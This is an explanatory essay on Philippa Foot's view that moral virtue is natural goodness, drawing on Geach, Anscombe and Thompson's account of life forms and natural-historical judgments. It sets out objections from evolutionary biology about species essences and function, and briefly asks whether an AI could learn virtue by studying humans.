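# Natural Goodness: Whether Virtue Rests on Facts About the Human Life Form, and Whether an AI Could Learn Them

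## What does it mean to say that moral goodness is natural goodness?

Natural goodness is the goodness that a living thing has as a member of its kind. An oak with deep, sturdy roots has it, and so does an owl that sees well at night. Neo-Aristotelian naturalism is the view that moral virtue and vice are forms of natural goodness and defect in human beings. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) gave the view its best-known statement in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). She drew on the work of her Oxford colleague Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001) and her former graduate student Michael Thompson. Rosalind Hursthouse developed her own version in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999).

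A virtue is a settled good trait of character, such as courage or justice, that shows in what a person does, wants, and counts as a reason. Naturalism in ethics is the position that moral facts belong to the natural world. A judgment is normative if it sets a standard that something can meet or fail to meet. The is-ought gap, which philosophers trace to David Hume, is the supposed impossibility of deducing what ought to be from premises that only describe what is.

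### Good of its kind

The view starts from Peter Geach's claim, in *Good and Evil* (1956), that "good" is always an attributive adjective. "This is a red book" can be split into "this is a book" and "this is red", so Geach called "red" predicative. He called "big" attributive because "this is a big flea" can't be split in the same way. If it could, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach tested "good" by imagining two people looking at a distant object. One sees that it is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, so together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it is a good car by combining information in this way, because a thing is always good as a thing of some kind, and the kind determines the standard.

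Geach's opponents replied that the standards for a good knife and a good stomach have nothing in common, so the only constant meaning left for "good" is that the speaker commends the thing. Geach answered by comparing "good" to "the square of". The number one multiplies by to get the square differs from number to number, yet "the square of" is not ambiguous, and each number has exactly one square. In the same way, the kind of thing fixes the standard for "good", whatever the speaker likes, so someone can call a man a good burglar without commending him.

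Foot used to make the point with a joke, which Hacker-Wright retells in *Philippa Foot's Metaethics* (2021). She would hold up a scrap of paper, ask her audience whether it was good, and offer to pass it round for a closer look.

The philosopher Charles Pigden objected that people sometimes call a thing bad without meaning that it is bad of its kind. A nuclear missile in perfect working order is an excellent missile, yet many would call it evil. Hacker-Wright doubts that Geach's paper contains an answer, but he finds two in Foot. The speaker may mean that such missiles are bad for human beings, or that nobody can use one and act well. Either reading makes sense of the remark, but both presuppose some standard for human life or human action, which Geach's grammar does not supply. Geach recognized this gap and admitted that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder than the step from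 "knife" to "good knife". He thought the difficulty could be solved but did not try to solve it in that paper.

Foot puts great weight on a difference between living things and artefacts such as knives. What makes a vacuum cleaner good depends on the interests of the people who clean with it, as she told Julian Baggini in the interview *The Natural*, but an oak's roots can be good even if nobody wants anything from the oak. *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness* (2017) accepts Geach's point but rejects Foot's next step. It argues that moral, natural and artefact evaluation all judge a thing by its kind, but that moral evaluation is not a variety of natural evaluation.

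### What human beings cannot do without

Foot took from Anscombe an idea about how a kind of life could set a standard. Aristotle listed several senses of "necessary", and in one of them a thing is necessary when some good cannot come about, or some evil cannot be avoided, without it. Vogler (2020), in *Aristotelian Necessity*, quotes Aquinas's explanation of Aristotle's examples. A man can stay alive without taking medicine or sailing to Aegina, but he needs the medicine to get rid of his illness and the voyage to collect his money. Anscombe applied this sense of "necessary" to human practices, and Foot named it "Aristotelian necessity".

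Promising was Anscombe's main example. As Nieswandt (2016) explains in *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, the argument starts from the fact that human beings constantly need to get one another to do things. Few people have authority over everyone whose help they need, few can threaten or reward others without harming themselves, and few are loved enough to get the rest of the help they need through affection. Promises get people to act where these other means fail. Human life therefore needs the practice of promising, in the sense that people could not otherwise obtain the goods that depend on it.

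Nieswandt separates the question of why a community should have the practice of promising from the question of why someone must keep a particular promise. The need for promising answers the first question, but Juliet must collect the children tomorrow because she promised Romeo she would. Anscombe had learned from Hume how hard it is to find a further reason behind that one. If we ask what Juliet does wrong by staying at home, the answer is that she breaks a promise, and if we ask what is wrong with that, the answer is the same. On Nieswandt's reading, the usefulness of the practice is background to the duty and does not justify it case by case. Aristotelian necessity is therefore a good argument that human beings need to be able to rely on one another's word, but a weaker argument that a particular person does wrong by breaking a particular promise when nobody would suffer by it.

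The two friends also differed over how much of ethics the idea could explain. According to Vogler, Anscombe came to insist that crucial parts of ethics could not be understood in these terms. Foot had fewer reservations. When Alex Voorhoeve asked her in *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009) whether she would settle what rights people have by looking at what individuals and societies need, she said she had "no doubt that this is the basis of moral requirements".

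### The thesis

Foot claims that calling a person morally bad is the same kind of judgment as calling a plant or animal defective, namely that the individual falls short of something its kind of life requires. Oaks live by standing in one place for a long time and drawing water from the soil, so an oak with feeble, shallow roots is defective. Deer escape predators by running, so a lame deer is defective, even if no predator ever comes near it. Human beings live by depending on one another, so a person who cheats whenever it benefits her is defective as a human being. Her defect is in her will, in what she wants and treats as a reason, rather than in her body.

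The standard comes from general statements about how a life form lives, such as "the wolf hunts in packs", and it varies with the form. Foot told Baggini that a deer that crouched to make itself small would be defective, and so would a hedgehog that ran. Human beings have powers that deer and hedgehogs lack, including language and the ability to see that something they want is bad for them, and these powers give them new ways to go wrong. Foot told Voorhoeve that an animal that liked alcohol and had enough of it would probably drink itself to death, while a person can foresee the effects and may control the urge. People therefore need temperance, and she asked him why that should be a different sort of need from a deer's need for swiftness.

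A living thing can be good as a member of its kind without prospering. Foot's example, which Lott (2018) discusses at length in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, is the swiftest deer in the herd, which runs ahead of the others into the hunter's trap. Lott insists that the link between an animal's excellence and its benefit is more than statistical, since the trap is bad for the deer precisely because it stops the deer from living as deer do. But the thesis that moral goodness is natural goodness does not guarantee that just people will benefit from being just.

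### What the view opposes, and two things it is not

Foot set out to defeat the view that moral judgments express attitudes. In her memoir of Foot, Hursthouse describes an Oxford where A. J. Ayer's subjectivism and Charles Stevenson's emotivism shaped the debate about ethics. On such theories, someone who calls cruelty wrong is voicing a feeling or attitude towards it, and a person who lacks the feeling can know all the facts and refuse the judgment without making a mistake. Foot returned to Oxford in 1945, just as the news of the concentration camps arrived. She told Voorhoeve that if these philosophers were right, nobody could say anything of substance to a Nazi with the words "we are right, and you are wrong", and there would only be a stand-off.

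That is a motive for wanting a theory to be false, but it took her decades to develop the arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts an example from her "Moral Beliefs" (1959), in which a man believes he has a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour. She argued that we cannot understand this as a moral view unless he can connect the clasping with some human good or harm. The example limits what can count as a moral opinion, but it doesn't show which moral opinions are true. To show that, she needed a general account of goodness, and by her own telling she did not see how to approach one until the mid-1980s, when Thompson was working out how descriptions of living things differ from other descriptions. He published the result in "The Representation of Life" (1995) and later in his book *Life and Action* (2008).

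Foot thought she could derive an "ought" from an "is" in one sentence, though her opponents held that this can't be done. Human children are born helpless, she told Baggini, and so they ought to be looked after. Baggini objected that someone who accepts the fact but denies the duty may be wicked but makes no logical error. Foot's answer depends on her account of reasons for action, according to which a child's hunger is a reason for an adult to feed it, whatever the adult wants.

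Hursthouse, in *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism* (2018), denies that Foot was trying to derive ethics from biology, least of all evolutionary biology. Readers often assume she was because her theory begins with roots and deer, and Foot gave them some reason to by writing of what living things need to do "just to survive". By "species" Foot and Thompson mean the everyday notion people use when they say what cats are like. Foot also does not equate the human good with leaving descendants. She wrote that an inability to have children is a defect in a human being, but that a decision not to have them need not be a defective decision.

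Poor eyesight and neglect of one's children are both natural defects in a human being, but only the neglect is a fault in how a person chooses. When people speak of morality, they usually mean the part of human natural goodness that concerns choice, so the view does not rank people morally by their health. Foot disliked the word "moral" for this part because the word suggests concern for others and leaves out a person's failure to look after himself, which she also counted as a defect of the will.

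### Three theories in one

Someone who finds this half convincing may be accepting one part of it and rejecting another. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson separates three layers in Foot's book, each depending on the one before, and he suspects that most objections to her confuse them.

Thompson calls the most abstract layer logical Footianism. It holds that nobody can tell what a living thing is doing without some idea of its form of life. Cell division, for example, is reproduction in a bacterium but part of growth and self-maintenance in a condor. Logical Footianism also holds that a life form could have practical reason, the capacity to decide what to do based on reasons, as one of its characteristic powers, just as doves have wings. In some such forms, this reasoning could go beyond finding the means to what one already wants. A creature of that sort might do something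 only because it had promised to. Thompson contrasts this view with two much stronger doctrines. A thoroughgoing Humean holds that no creature could reason about action except by working out means to its ends. Kant held that any creature able to reason about action must also be capable of reasoning that goes beyond means. Thompson thinks that the forms of practical reason can differ between kinds of creature, as colour vision does.

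Logical Footianism is not about human beings in particular. Local Footianism adds that human beings properly act on reasons of the further sort. Someone could accept the logical claim and deny the local one, on the ground that human reason only ever serves appetite, even if some other intelligent species might be different. Thompson responds by arguing from appearances. People call choices good or bad, and advise for and against them, without first studying the chooser's aims. Once we grant that such thoughts could be true of some possible creature, we need a reason to think they are false of us. This argument only shifts the burden of proof, since the Humean may still find another explanation for the way people talk.

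According to substantive Footianism, these are roughly the reasons involved in the traditional virtues of justice, benevolence and prudence. The famous immoralists reject this claim. Callicles, who in Plato's *Gorgias* maintains that it is right by nature for the strong to take more than the weak, has a different conception of a good human life, though he does not think that reason merely serves whatever desires a person has. Thompson allows that there might be a species for which Hobbes was right, whose members reason soundly when they consider only their present aims and future interests. The dispute is over whether human beings are that species, and no analysis of the word "good" or of the concept of life can settle it.

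The last layer needs facts about human beings, and it matters how we learn them. A botanist can learn what roots oaks need without caring about oaks. If justice is a virtue because of facts about our species, then perhaps an inquirer with no moral opinions, possibly an AI, could discover that it is a virtue by studying human beings in the same way. Thompson does not believe the facts can be learned this way. He writes that we do not properly discover "from a close study of human life" that justice belongs to sound human reasoning. In his view, we know this from the inside, because treating considerations of justice as reasons is part of what makes us the kind of creature we are.

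## How does a description of a species become a standard for its members?

Foot's comparison of injustice with shallow roots assumes that someone who knows how oaks live can tell that a particular oak is defective, whatever she herself wants from oaks. To a critic this looks like the step from "is" to "ought" that philosophers since Hume have warned against. Foot's defence comes from Thompson, who argued that people already refer to a kind and its way of living in even the plainest descriptions of a plant or animal. If he is right, calling an oak defective adds much less to a description of it than the critic thinks.

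### Five judgments about a jellyfish

In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson imagines a jellyfish expert who finds an unfamiliar animal on a distant reef. It is a tiny jelly with stubby tentacles, an unusual number of mouths and a thin bell that spreads over the rest of its body like an umbrella. At first she takes it for a damaged cross jelly, a known species, and wonders whether a pollutant has stunted it. Then she finds that the reef is full of them, and so is a second reef many miles to the south, beyond the reach of any such pollutant. She concludes that they are a new species, names it the umbrella jelly and begins to write a monograph about it. Thompson sorts the judgments the expert can now make into five types.

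| Type | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Life-form attribution | X is an S | This is an umbrella jelly |
| B. Natural-historical judgment | The S is, has or does F | The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles |
| C. Vital description | This S is, has or does G | This umbrella jelly is swimming upwards |
| D. Judgment of natural goodness or defect | This S is sound or defective, as an S, in that it is, has or does H | This umbrella jelly is defective in that it lacks a tentacle |
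| E. Judgment of natural standard | An S is sound or defective in some respect if it is, has or does G | An umbrella jelly is defective if it lacks a tentacle |

The monograph consists of natural-historical judgments, which Foot calls Aristotelian categoricals. They describe the life form, and the expert writes them in a timeless present. She says that the individual jelly in front of her was once a polyp and is now a medusa, the free-swimming adult stage. But when she describes the species, she writes that the umbrella jelly is first an egg, then a polyp, then a medusa, and she can write this in any season. Thompson calls the complete set of such true judgments the natural history of the kind. They form a system because the expert explains some of them by others. For example, she explains the shape of the bell by the way the animal swims.

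Vital descriptions depend on the natural history. The bell contracts both when the jelly swims and when it reacts to a predator, and the expert can tell the two movements apart only because she knows how umbrella jellies swim and defend themselves. She can also identify the reproductive organs of a specimen that has never reproduced, even if she will dissect it before it can. Nothing in that animal's own history connects those organs with reproduction, so she recognises them from what she has learned about other jellies. The natural history also depends on vital descriptions, since everything in her monograph came from watching individual jellies.

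Whether an individual is defective depends on what kind of thing it is. While the expert took her first specimen for a cross jelly, she thought it was badly deformed, and she would have been right if it had been one. Once she knew it was an umbrella jelly, she could see that it was sound apart from a few broken tentacles. The animal had not changed, but she had learned which standard applied to it. Thompson allows that people can also judge an individual by other standards. A Japanese black pine may be badly deformed as a pine and still win a prize at a bonsai show.

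In this story the expert learns everything by observation, including which jellyfish are defective. Thompson thinks we know our own life form partly in another way, but he accepts that we learn about jellyfish, ferns and bacteria by observation.

### Why these judgments are not statistics

When the expert writes that the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles, she isn't reporting an average, which is probably lower because tentacles break off. Anscombe first made this point about human teeth. As Foot remarked to Voorhoeve, human beings have 32 teeth, but very few people have all of them.

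The eggs are a stronger case because almost all of them die. Suppose that each female lays 500 eggs in her life, that half of all jellies are female, and that the population stays the same size. Each pair of parents must then leave, on average, two offspring that reach maturity, so only 0.4 per cent of eggs develop into adults. The expert's statement that the egg develops into a polyp and the polyp into a medusa is still true. If she were recording what mostly happens, she would have to write that the egg dies. The development she describes could not be the usual outcome for long, because, as Thompson remarks, the seas would fill with "gelatinous goo". If even half the eggs developed, each pair would leave 250 adults, and the population would grow 125-fold in one generation and almost two-million-fold in three.

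A monarch butterfly caterpillar, for example, goes through five larval stages, shedding its skin between them, before it forms a chrysalis and emerges as an adult. More than 90 per cent of monarchs die before adulthood, but a field guide that lists five stages is still correct. Thompson used the monarch in *The Representation of Life* (1995). If its life cycle were a record of what mostly happens, he suggested, monarchs would be so common that nobody would need to visit the valley in Mexico where they gather to see large numbers of them.

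Natural-historical judgments can also be combined in a way that statistical ones can't. If the umbrella jelly is F, and the umbrella jelly is G, then the umbrella jelly is both F and G. But suppose that 99 per cent of mature jellies have tentacle 1, 99 per cent have tentacle 2, and so on up to 144, and that each tentacle is lost independently of the others. Then most jellies have any given tentacle, but only about 24 per cent have all 144. The expert can combine as many of her judgments as she likes and still have a true description of the umbrella jelly, though, as Thompson accepts, it will probably fit no jelly that ever lived.

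The inference needs more care than he gives it there. "Mallards lay eggs" and "mallards have glossy green heads" are both true, but only females lay eggs and only males have green heads. Anyone who applied both sentences to every mallard would have to call every drake defective for laying no eggs. Thompson's examples usually avoid this problem. He writes, for instance, that "the mature female" bobcat bears two to four cubs in spring. A natural history therefore has to specify sex and stage of life before anyone can judge an individual by it.

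Thompson argues that we can't tell what counts as interference until we know a species' natural history, so we can't rescue the statistical reading by adding a hidden condition, that the egg develops into an adult if nothing interferes. Bobcat cubs, for example, die if their mother leaves them alone and develop if she nurses them. We see her nursing as part of their natural development, rather than as interference, because we know that bobcats nurse their young. Caterpillars, by contrast, set off by themselves and start to eat.

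An appeal to normal conditions fails for a similar reason. When people say that water is a liquid, they have room temperature in mind, which is normal for us, not for water. But the altitude and vegetation that bobcats need to breed are part of how bobcats live, so listing them adds to the description of the species.

Another proposal is that these judgments are already about what ought to be. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, suggested that "the horse is a four-legged animal" might mean that all properly constituted horses have four legs. Thompson asks what a properly constituted horse is. If it is one that passes a vet's inspection, many things that are true of "the horse" will fall outside the inspection. If it is a horse that is as it should be in every respect, there has probably never been one. Logicians count any statement about all the members of an empty class as true,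 so it would be true that the horse has wings. We could say instead that every horse ought to have four legs, but this "ought" would have to concern horses as horses, unlike the "ought" of someone who thinks every cockroach ought to die. We would have to go back to what horses are like to explain it.

Thompson therefore explains defect by natural history, not natural history by defect. His rule is that from "the S is F" and "this S is not F" we may infer that this S is defective in that it is not F. The order matters for Foot's project because if a statement about how oaks live were a disguised statement about how oaks ought to be, deriving a standard from it would be no achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a stronger view to Foot, that understanding living things is irreducibly normative. The two descriptions are compatible if "the S is F" is a plain statement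 of fact that nobody can understand without being able to tell when an individual falls short.

### Mosquitoes, carburettors and cats

Linguists use "generic" for sentences that generalise without a word like "all" or "most", such as "tigers have stripes". Natural-historical judgments usually take this form, but Thompson doubts that a theory of generic sentences would explain them, because he thinks such sentences express a "rag-bag" of different kinds of thought in similar wording.

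"Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is a useful test because it resembles the sentence about the eggs. It is true, although only a tiny minority of mosquitoes carry the virus. If a natural-historical judgment were simply a generalisation that can survive many exceptions, this would be one. Thompson's rule would then imply that a mosquito without the virus has something wrong with it, which is absurd. People accept the sentence because the virus is dangerous to them, but a mosquito doesn't need the virus to feed or breed. The sentence is a warning to people, and its many exceptions don't make it a description of how mosquitoes live.

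Other generic sentences are rough statistics. If most swans in a park are tame, a visitor may say that the swans there are tame, and a wild one will be unusual. Thompson compares his rule about defect with a rule about oddness, which lets us infer from "most A's are F" and "this A is not F" that this A is odd. What most A's are like has little to do with this one. But the way umbrella jellies live has "everything" to do with an individual umbrella jelly, Thompson says, because we relied on that way of living when we identified its tentacles and bell.

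Whether a sentence is a natural-historical judgment also depends on context, so its wording can't settle the question. "The domestic cat has four legs" belongs in a field guide, but someone who exclaims "The domestic cat has three legs!" is talking about a particular cat, Tibbles. Thompson therefore looks at how natural-historical judgments connect with one another. We can join two of them with "in order that", as in "The plant has bright flowers in order that insects should spread its pollen." If the whole is true, both parts are true. This doesn't hold for human purposes, since a man may step behind a pillar to avoid a professor who sees him anyway.

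Sentences about artefacts and techniques, such as "A carburettor mixes air and fuel" and "A lye bath hardens leather", also pass this test. But they could not be true if nobody had any idea of carburettors or tanning, because a technique exists only if somebody has thought of it. A deep-sea jelly has its way of living even if no human being has ever seen it. This gives Thompson a logical basis for the distinction Foot relied on between oaks and vacuum cleaners, although he admits that other kinds of generalisation may share the marks he has listed.

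### Why we cannot do without life forms

A sceptic could admit that people talk this way and still suggest that we stop. We could instead describe each organism as a physical system, without referring to kinds or their ways of living. Thompson replies that we could then no longer identify the organisms either. Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, call this his transcendental argument, meaning an argument that some kind of thought or experience, which we plainly have, would be impossible unless a certain condition held.

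1. To recognise an individual as alive, we have to recognise something that it does as a life process, such as digestion, growth or reproduction.
2. To recognise an event as digestion, growth or reproduction, we have to understand it as part of the life of a certain kind of organism.
3. So, to recognise an individual as alive, we have to think of it, at least vaguely, as having some life form.

Step 1 seems close to a truism, since to be alive just is to undergo processes of this sort. In *The Representation of Life*, Thompson argues that we can't pick out living things by some simpler feature, without mentioning life processes. He takes a list of "signs of life" from a college biology textbook and shows that non-living things seem to meet it too. A snowy hillside responds to a stimulus, in a way, when yodelling sets off an avalanche. Asphalt takes energy from its surroundings and converts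 it on a sunny day, and a rubbish heap grows. To exclude these cases, we have to add that living things respond, convert energy and grow in the way that living things do. Thompson admits that this is circular. He concludes that nobody can define life without this circularity, and that we should look instead at how we describe living things.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the main example is again cell division, which is reproduction in an amoeba but growth or repair in human skin. A closer look through a microscope would not reveal this difference. Very different physical events can also be the same life process. Thompson imagines a descendant of today's sharks that feeds by filtering plankton through structures on its sides. It still chases and swallows small fish, which an observer would mistake for eating, but their flesh never enters its bloodstream. The flesh turns into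 a foul brew that the animal spews out to frighten predators.

Thompson uses a thought experiment to answer the obvious objection that the amoeba and the human cell undergo different processes because their DNA differs. Laboratories keep human cells multiplying in vats for years. Suppose a lake in South America happened to have the same chemistry as such a vat, and a cell exactly like one of the laboratory's appeared in it by accident and began to divide. In time the lake would contain a species of one-celled organisms, and their division would be reproduction. The vat would contain only human tissue, even though no test on a sample could distinguish that tissue from the organisms in the lake.

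A critic may accept all of these cases and still resist step 2, because they directly show only that we need some wider context, which might not be a kind. The dividing skin cell is part of a larger body that it helps to maintain, and the amoeba isn't, so perhaps we need to look only at the whole individual organism. The best reply is the jelly that dies without reproducing. Nothing it ever does as a whole makes its reproductive organs reproductive, so we have to refer to how such jellies reproduce.

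Thompson draws a more extreme conclusion. He imagines that lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact physical duplicate of him. He claims the duplicate has no arms, ears or brain and is not even alive, because it belongs to no life form that could make one part of it an arm and another an ear. Many people will find this harder to believe than any premise that leads to it, but Lockhart and Lott's version of the argument doesn't require it. Their conclusion is about what we must do to recognise something as alive. A doctor who examined the duplicate would find arms and ears because she thought of it as human, whether or not she was mistaken.

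If the argument succeeds, biologists can't replace talk of life forms with something more scientific, because they use the idea whenever they identify an organ or a process. But the argument doesn't establish any facts about a particular species. Lockhart and Lott stress that we know how many legs an armadillo has only by looking at armadillos. Someone can also bring the wrong idea of a life form to an animal, as happened when the expert saw a deformed cross jelly. Two larger questions remain open: what makes one natural-historical judgment true and a competing one false, and whether life forms exist in nature or only in our way of thinking about it.

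Getting from recognising an organism to evaluating it requires some further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a fern with a puddle of rainwater. Both can get bigger, but only the fern's growth can go wrong. Someone who understands a fern's growth must be able, in principle, to distinguish it from a growth caused by blight, which requires some idea of how a fern's life normally unfolds. This is a good reason to think that anyone who can recognise an organism can also recognise some defects in it. It is a weaker reason to think that every departure from the species' natural history is a defect, a claim Foot rejected.

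### Foot's derivation

Foot's example was the blue tit, a European bird with a round blue patch on its head. By Thompson's rule, a blue tit without the patch would be defective. Foot thought it would only be unusual, because as far as she knew the patch plays no part in the bird's life. By contrast, a peacock's bright tail attracts a mate, so a peacock with a dull tail is defective. Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, makes the same point about the heart. The heart pumps blood and makes a beating sound, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective.

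Foot therefore restricted the rule to features that have a function, meaning a part to play in the life cycle of the species. In plants and animals, a feature has a function if it contributes, directly or indirectly, to self-maintenance or reproduction, as defence, feeding and nest-building do. With this restriction, she could set out how to judge a member of a species from a description of the species. Voorhoeve summarises the procedure in his interview with her, and it is easiest to follow with the example of the free-riding wolf from *Natural Goodness*.

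1. Describe the life cycle of the kind: how it develops, keeps itself alive and reproduces. A wolf must eat to stay alive and to raise its young.
2. Say how this kind of organism achieves those ends, and which of its features play a part. Wolves get their food by hunting together in packs.
3. Derive a norm for members of the kind. A wolf should take part in the hunt.
4. Compare an individual with the norm. This wolf eats from the kill but does not join in the hunt, so it is defective in that respect.

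None of the steps involves what anyone wants from wolves. Land explains in *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot* why this mattered to Foot. If "good" only expressed approval or a recommendation, calling an oak's roots good would mean saying which roots one should choose if one were an oak, and Foot thought that absurd.

The free-riding wolf may have nothing wrong with its body and may do very well for itself, since it gets the meat without risking a kick from an elk. Foot still calls it defective, as she does a bee that finds nectar but doesn't do the dance that would tell the other bees where it is. In both cases the standard comes from how the species lives, and members of a social species live partly by what they do for others. Foot needed an example like this to claim later that injustice is a defect in people even when they benefit from it.

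A critic may ask why free riding isn't just another way wolves get their food. Foot could answer that the free rider eats only because other wolves hunt, so a pack of only free riders would starve. That is a good answer for wolves as she describes them, but it would be less convincing for a species in which a stable minority lives off the rest, because a full account of how that species feeds itself would seem to include the minority's method.

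The restriction to functional features makes the verdicts depend on biological facts, and Foot could be wrong about those. Experiments in the late 1990s found that the feathers on a blue tit's head reflect ultraviolet light, which birds can see, and that females prefer males whose crests reflect it most brightly. If so, the patch is more like the peacock's tail than Foot supposed, and a male without it may be defective. That would undermine her example but not her principle. Foot had more difficulty with human teeth. Voorhoeve objected that people get along well with a few missing, so it was hard to see why they needed the full set. Foot replied that people usually lose teeth through accident or decay, so the loss is still connected with ill health, but she admitted that teeth weren't the best example.

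A feature can help an individual survive without meeting the standard for its kind. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, considers a slow deer that escapes predators because its coat happens to hide it. Deer characteristically escape by running, so on Foot's view this deer is still defective, and its camouflage is a lucky accident. Land concludes that Foot must be able to distinguish a functional contribution to survival from an accidental one, and that she can do so only by reference to how the kind characteristically survives. The second step of the derivation therefore matters as much as the first. The ends of survival and reproduction are much the same across species, but the norms differ because oaks, owls and wolves achieve those ends by different means.

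This raises the problem of which circumstances to consider. A zookeeper may prefer a gentle tiger, and gentleness may make the tiger's life in the zoo go better. Foot told Voorhoeve that gentleness could still be a defect, because a zoo is not a tiger's natural habitat and very few predators live in one. But she allowed that foxes that have moved into cities, where they can find food without much speed, might need different things from rural foxes, and she wasn't troubled that she could draw no exact line. That is reasonable for a general account of a way of judging, but it means the derivation can't settle cases in which a species is changing how it lives.

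A kind's way of life may also be dangerous to its members. Lott considers bull elk, which fight over females every autumn and often injure one another. The derivation starts from how elk do live, not from how they could be designed to live more safely, so a bull that can't fight is defective as an elk even if it avoids injury. Lott also holds that fighting is good for the elk, because it exercises the powers that make up an elk's life, and that only the injuries are bad for it. One can doubt this and still accept that a bull that can't fight is defective.

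Foot defines function by survival and reproduction, but she distinguishes it from what evolutionary biologists call an adaptation, a feature that natural selection favoured because of what it did. In a passage that Millum quotes, she writes that to call a feature an adaptation is to place it "in the history of a species", whereas a feature with a function has a place in the lives of the individuals that belong to the species at a certain time. For example, the kiwi's tiny wings descend from wings that natural selection shaped for flight, but flight is no part of the kiwi's natural history, so a kiwi's inability to fly is not a defect. Thompson agrees with Foot, and adds that God's intentions would be just as irrelevant as natural selection. If God had created a species in order to have plenty of pink fur along the banks of a river in Pennsylvania, this would make no difference to what the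 fur does in the animal's life.

People can discover a function without knowing anything about evolution. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood round the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. This seems to support Foot's view, but functions could still be products of evolution, just as water was H₂O before anyone knew it was. Millum argues along these lines that biologists' evolutionary notion of function explains more than Foot's and should correct it wherever the two disagree.

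## Does modern biology leave room for species natures and natural functions?

Foot's derivation depends on true statements about how "the wolf" or "the oak" lives and what its parts are for. Evolutionary biology seems to cast doubt on both kinds of statement. Species change and branch, so it is doubtful that each has a nature of its own. Natural selection also seems to explain why animals have hearts without referring to what is good for an animal.

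### Species without essences

An essence, in the traditional sense, is a set of properties that every member of a kind has, that nothing else has, and that explains what the members are like. Gold has one, since an atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. Species don't seem to have one. Their members vary genetically, and offspring can lose almost any trait through mutation. Most philosophers of biology therefore think of a species as a lineage of populations with a beginning and an end. On this view, an organism belongs to a species by descent, much as a person belongs to a family, rather than by having certain traits.

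The philosopher of science Tim Lewens, in *Human nature* (2012), concluded that Aristotelian species natures have no basis in biological fact. He thought the only biologically respectable notion of human nature is a very permissive one that covers whatever the species as a whole is reliably disposed to do. He added that people find the Aristotelian notion tempting, and psychologists have found signs of this in early childhood. In experiments published in 1991, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman told young children about a calf that went to live among pigs. The children generally expected it to grow up to moo and have a straight tail, as if something inside the calf made it a cow. In *Human nature and respect for the evolutionarily given*, Powell finds that even biologically sophisticated writers on human enhancement are prone to essentialist thinking.

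A bias of this kind is a reason to check a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. The children were right about the calf, even if they were wrong about why. Lewens charged that Foot and Thompson had shown "only that people are intuitive Aristotelians", and not that anyone ought to be one. *Is There a Role for ‘Human Nature’ in Debates About Human Enhancement?* (2015) replies that Thompson did argue for the view, on the grounds that we can't identify anything as alive without the idea of a life form. It adds that Lewens had said he would not address the most important parts of the case.

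According to the same paper, life forms change through selection, mutation and drift, and are neither unchanging essences nor hidden microscopic structures. Natural-historical judgments allow exceptions, so they don't require a property that all members share. Their timeless present tense is also compatible with evolution. "The dodo has two wings" is still true, although dodos died out in the seventeenth century. If a lineage changes enough, a different description will be true of its later members. There may be no exact date when that description starts to apply, a difficulty biologists also face when they divide a lineage into successive species.

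Variation among individuals is harder for Foot's theory to accommodate than change in a species. Evolution depends on individuals that differ from their parents in ways that help them. Suppose that one bird in a species of seed-eaters begins to live on insects and does well. Foot's procedure seems to count the bird as defective because its kind does not feed that way, even if its descendants will one day make insect-eating the norm. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, argues that for this reason the standard view misjudges individuals with uniquely adaptive adjustments. On Land's reading, Foot would call a slow deer defective even if its camouflage saved it, so she would probably have accepted the verdict on the bird, though it is awkward for a theory that is supposed to describe living things as they are.

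### Sixty years or a hundred and ten?

Lewens returned to the subject in *Species Natures* (2020), which Lockhart and Lott quote at length. This time he granted, for the sake of argument, that we have to think of organisms as having life forms, but asked what makes one description of a life form true and a competing one false. Foot and Thompson have already ruled out the two obvious answers, which are what most members of the species do and how the species evolved.

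The evidence about a species can fit several incompatible accounts of its nature, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose one naturalist writes that the human being lives until 110, and another that it lives until 60. Hardly anyone reaches 110, but the first naturalist can reply that everyone who dies sooner is defective in that respect. Lewens also imagines two naturalists who disagree about whether chimpanzees characteristically kill newborns. Each could build a consistent natural history around his own answer, because any number of chimpanzees might be malfunctioning.

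Lockhart and Lott distinguish two versions of the complaint. The metaphysical version is that no fact makes one natural history true and its competitor false. The epistemic version is that even if there is such a fact, nobody could discover it.

They answer the metaphysical version by saying that a natural-historical judgment is true when the world contains, or once contained, organisms with the parts and processes it describes. "The zebra's kidneys help balance the fluid in its body" is true because zebras exist and have kidneys that do this. "The zebra's kidneys store its sperm" is false because no such process occurs. In their view, anyone who insists that statistics or evolutionary history must underlie these facts assumes what Foot and Thompson deny.

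They reject both numbers for the human lifespan because some true judgments state a range. According to the US Department of the Interior, sea otters have between 600,000 and 1,000,000 hair follicles per square inch. They have no blubber, so they depend on their fur for warmth. An otter with 900,000 follicles per square inch is not defective for falling short of a million, but one with 100,000 is, because its fur would presumably not keep it warm. Similarly, "the human being" does not live to any specific age, but it is false that it lives to four, since a child of four has not finished developing.

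The otter is a good example because its need for warmth explains why 100,000 follicles are too few. Human development gives a similar reason for a lower limit on the lifespan, but Lockhart and Lott offer none for the upper limit, so Lewens could ask whether the range stops at 80 or at 110. The best answer is probably that such fine-grained questions have no answer, although coarser ones do. Lewens mentions this view himself and does not argue against it.

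Lockhart and Lott answer the epistemic version by saying that we learn about life forms through observation. An ornithologist who sees an unfamiliar bird swoop from a tree and seize a mouse can judge that it is hunting, and can tentatively conclude that birds of this kind hunt mice. He can learn about the kind from one individual because he already sees it as a bird of some kind, and he may revise his conclusion after later observations. A primatologist's claims about chimpanzees are more reasonable than the claim that chimpanzees fly by flapping their arms and that every chimpanzee anyone has seen is defective, even though the latter is consistent.

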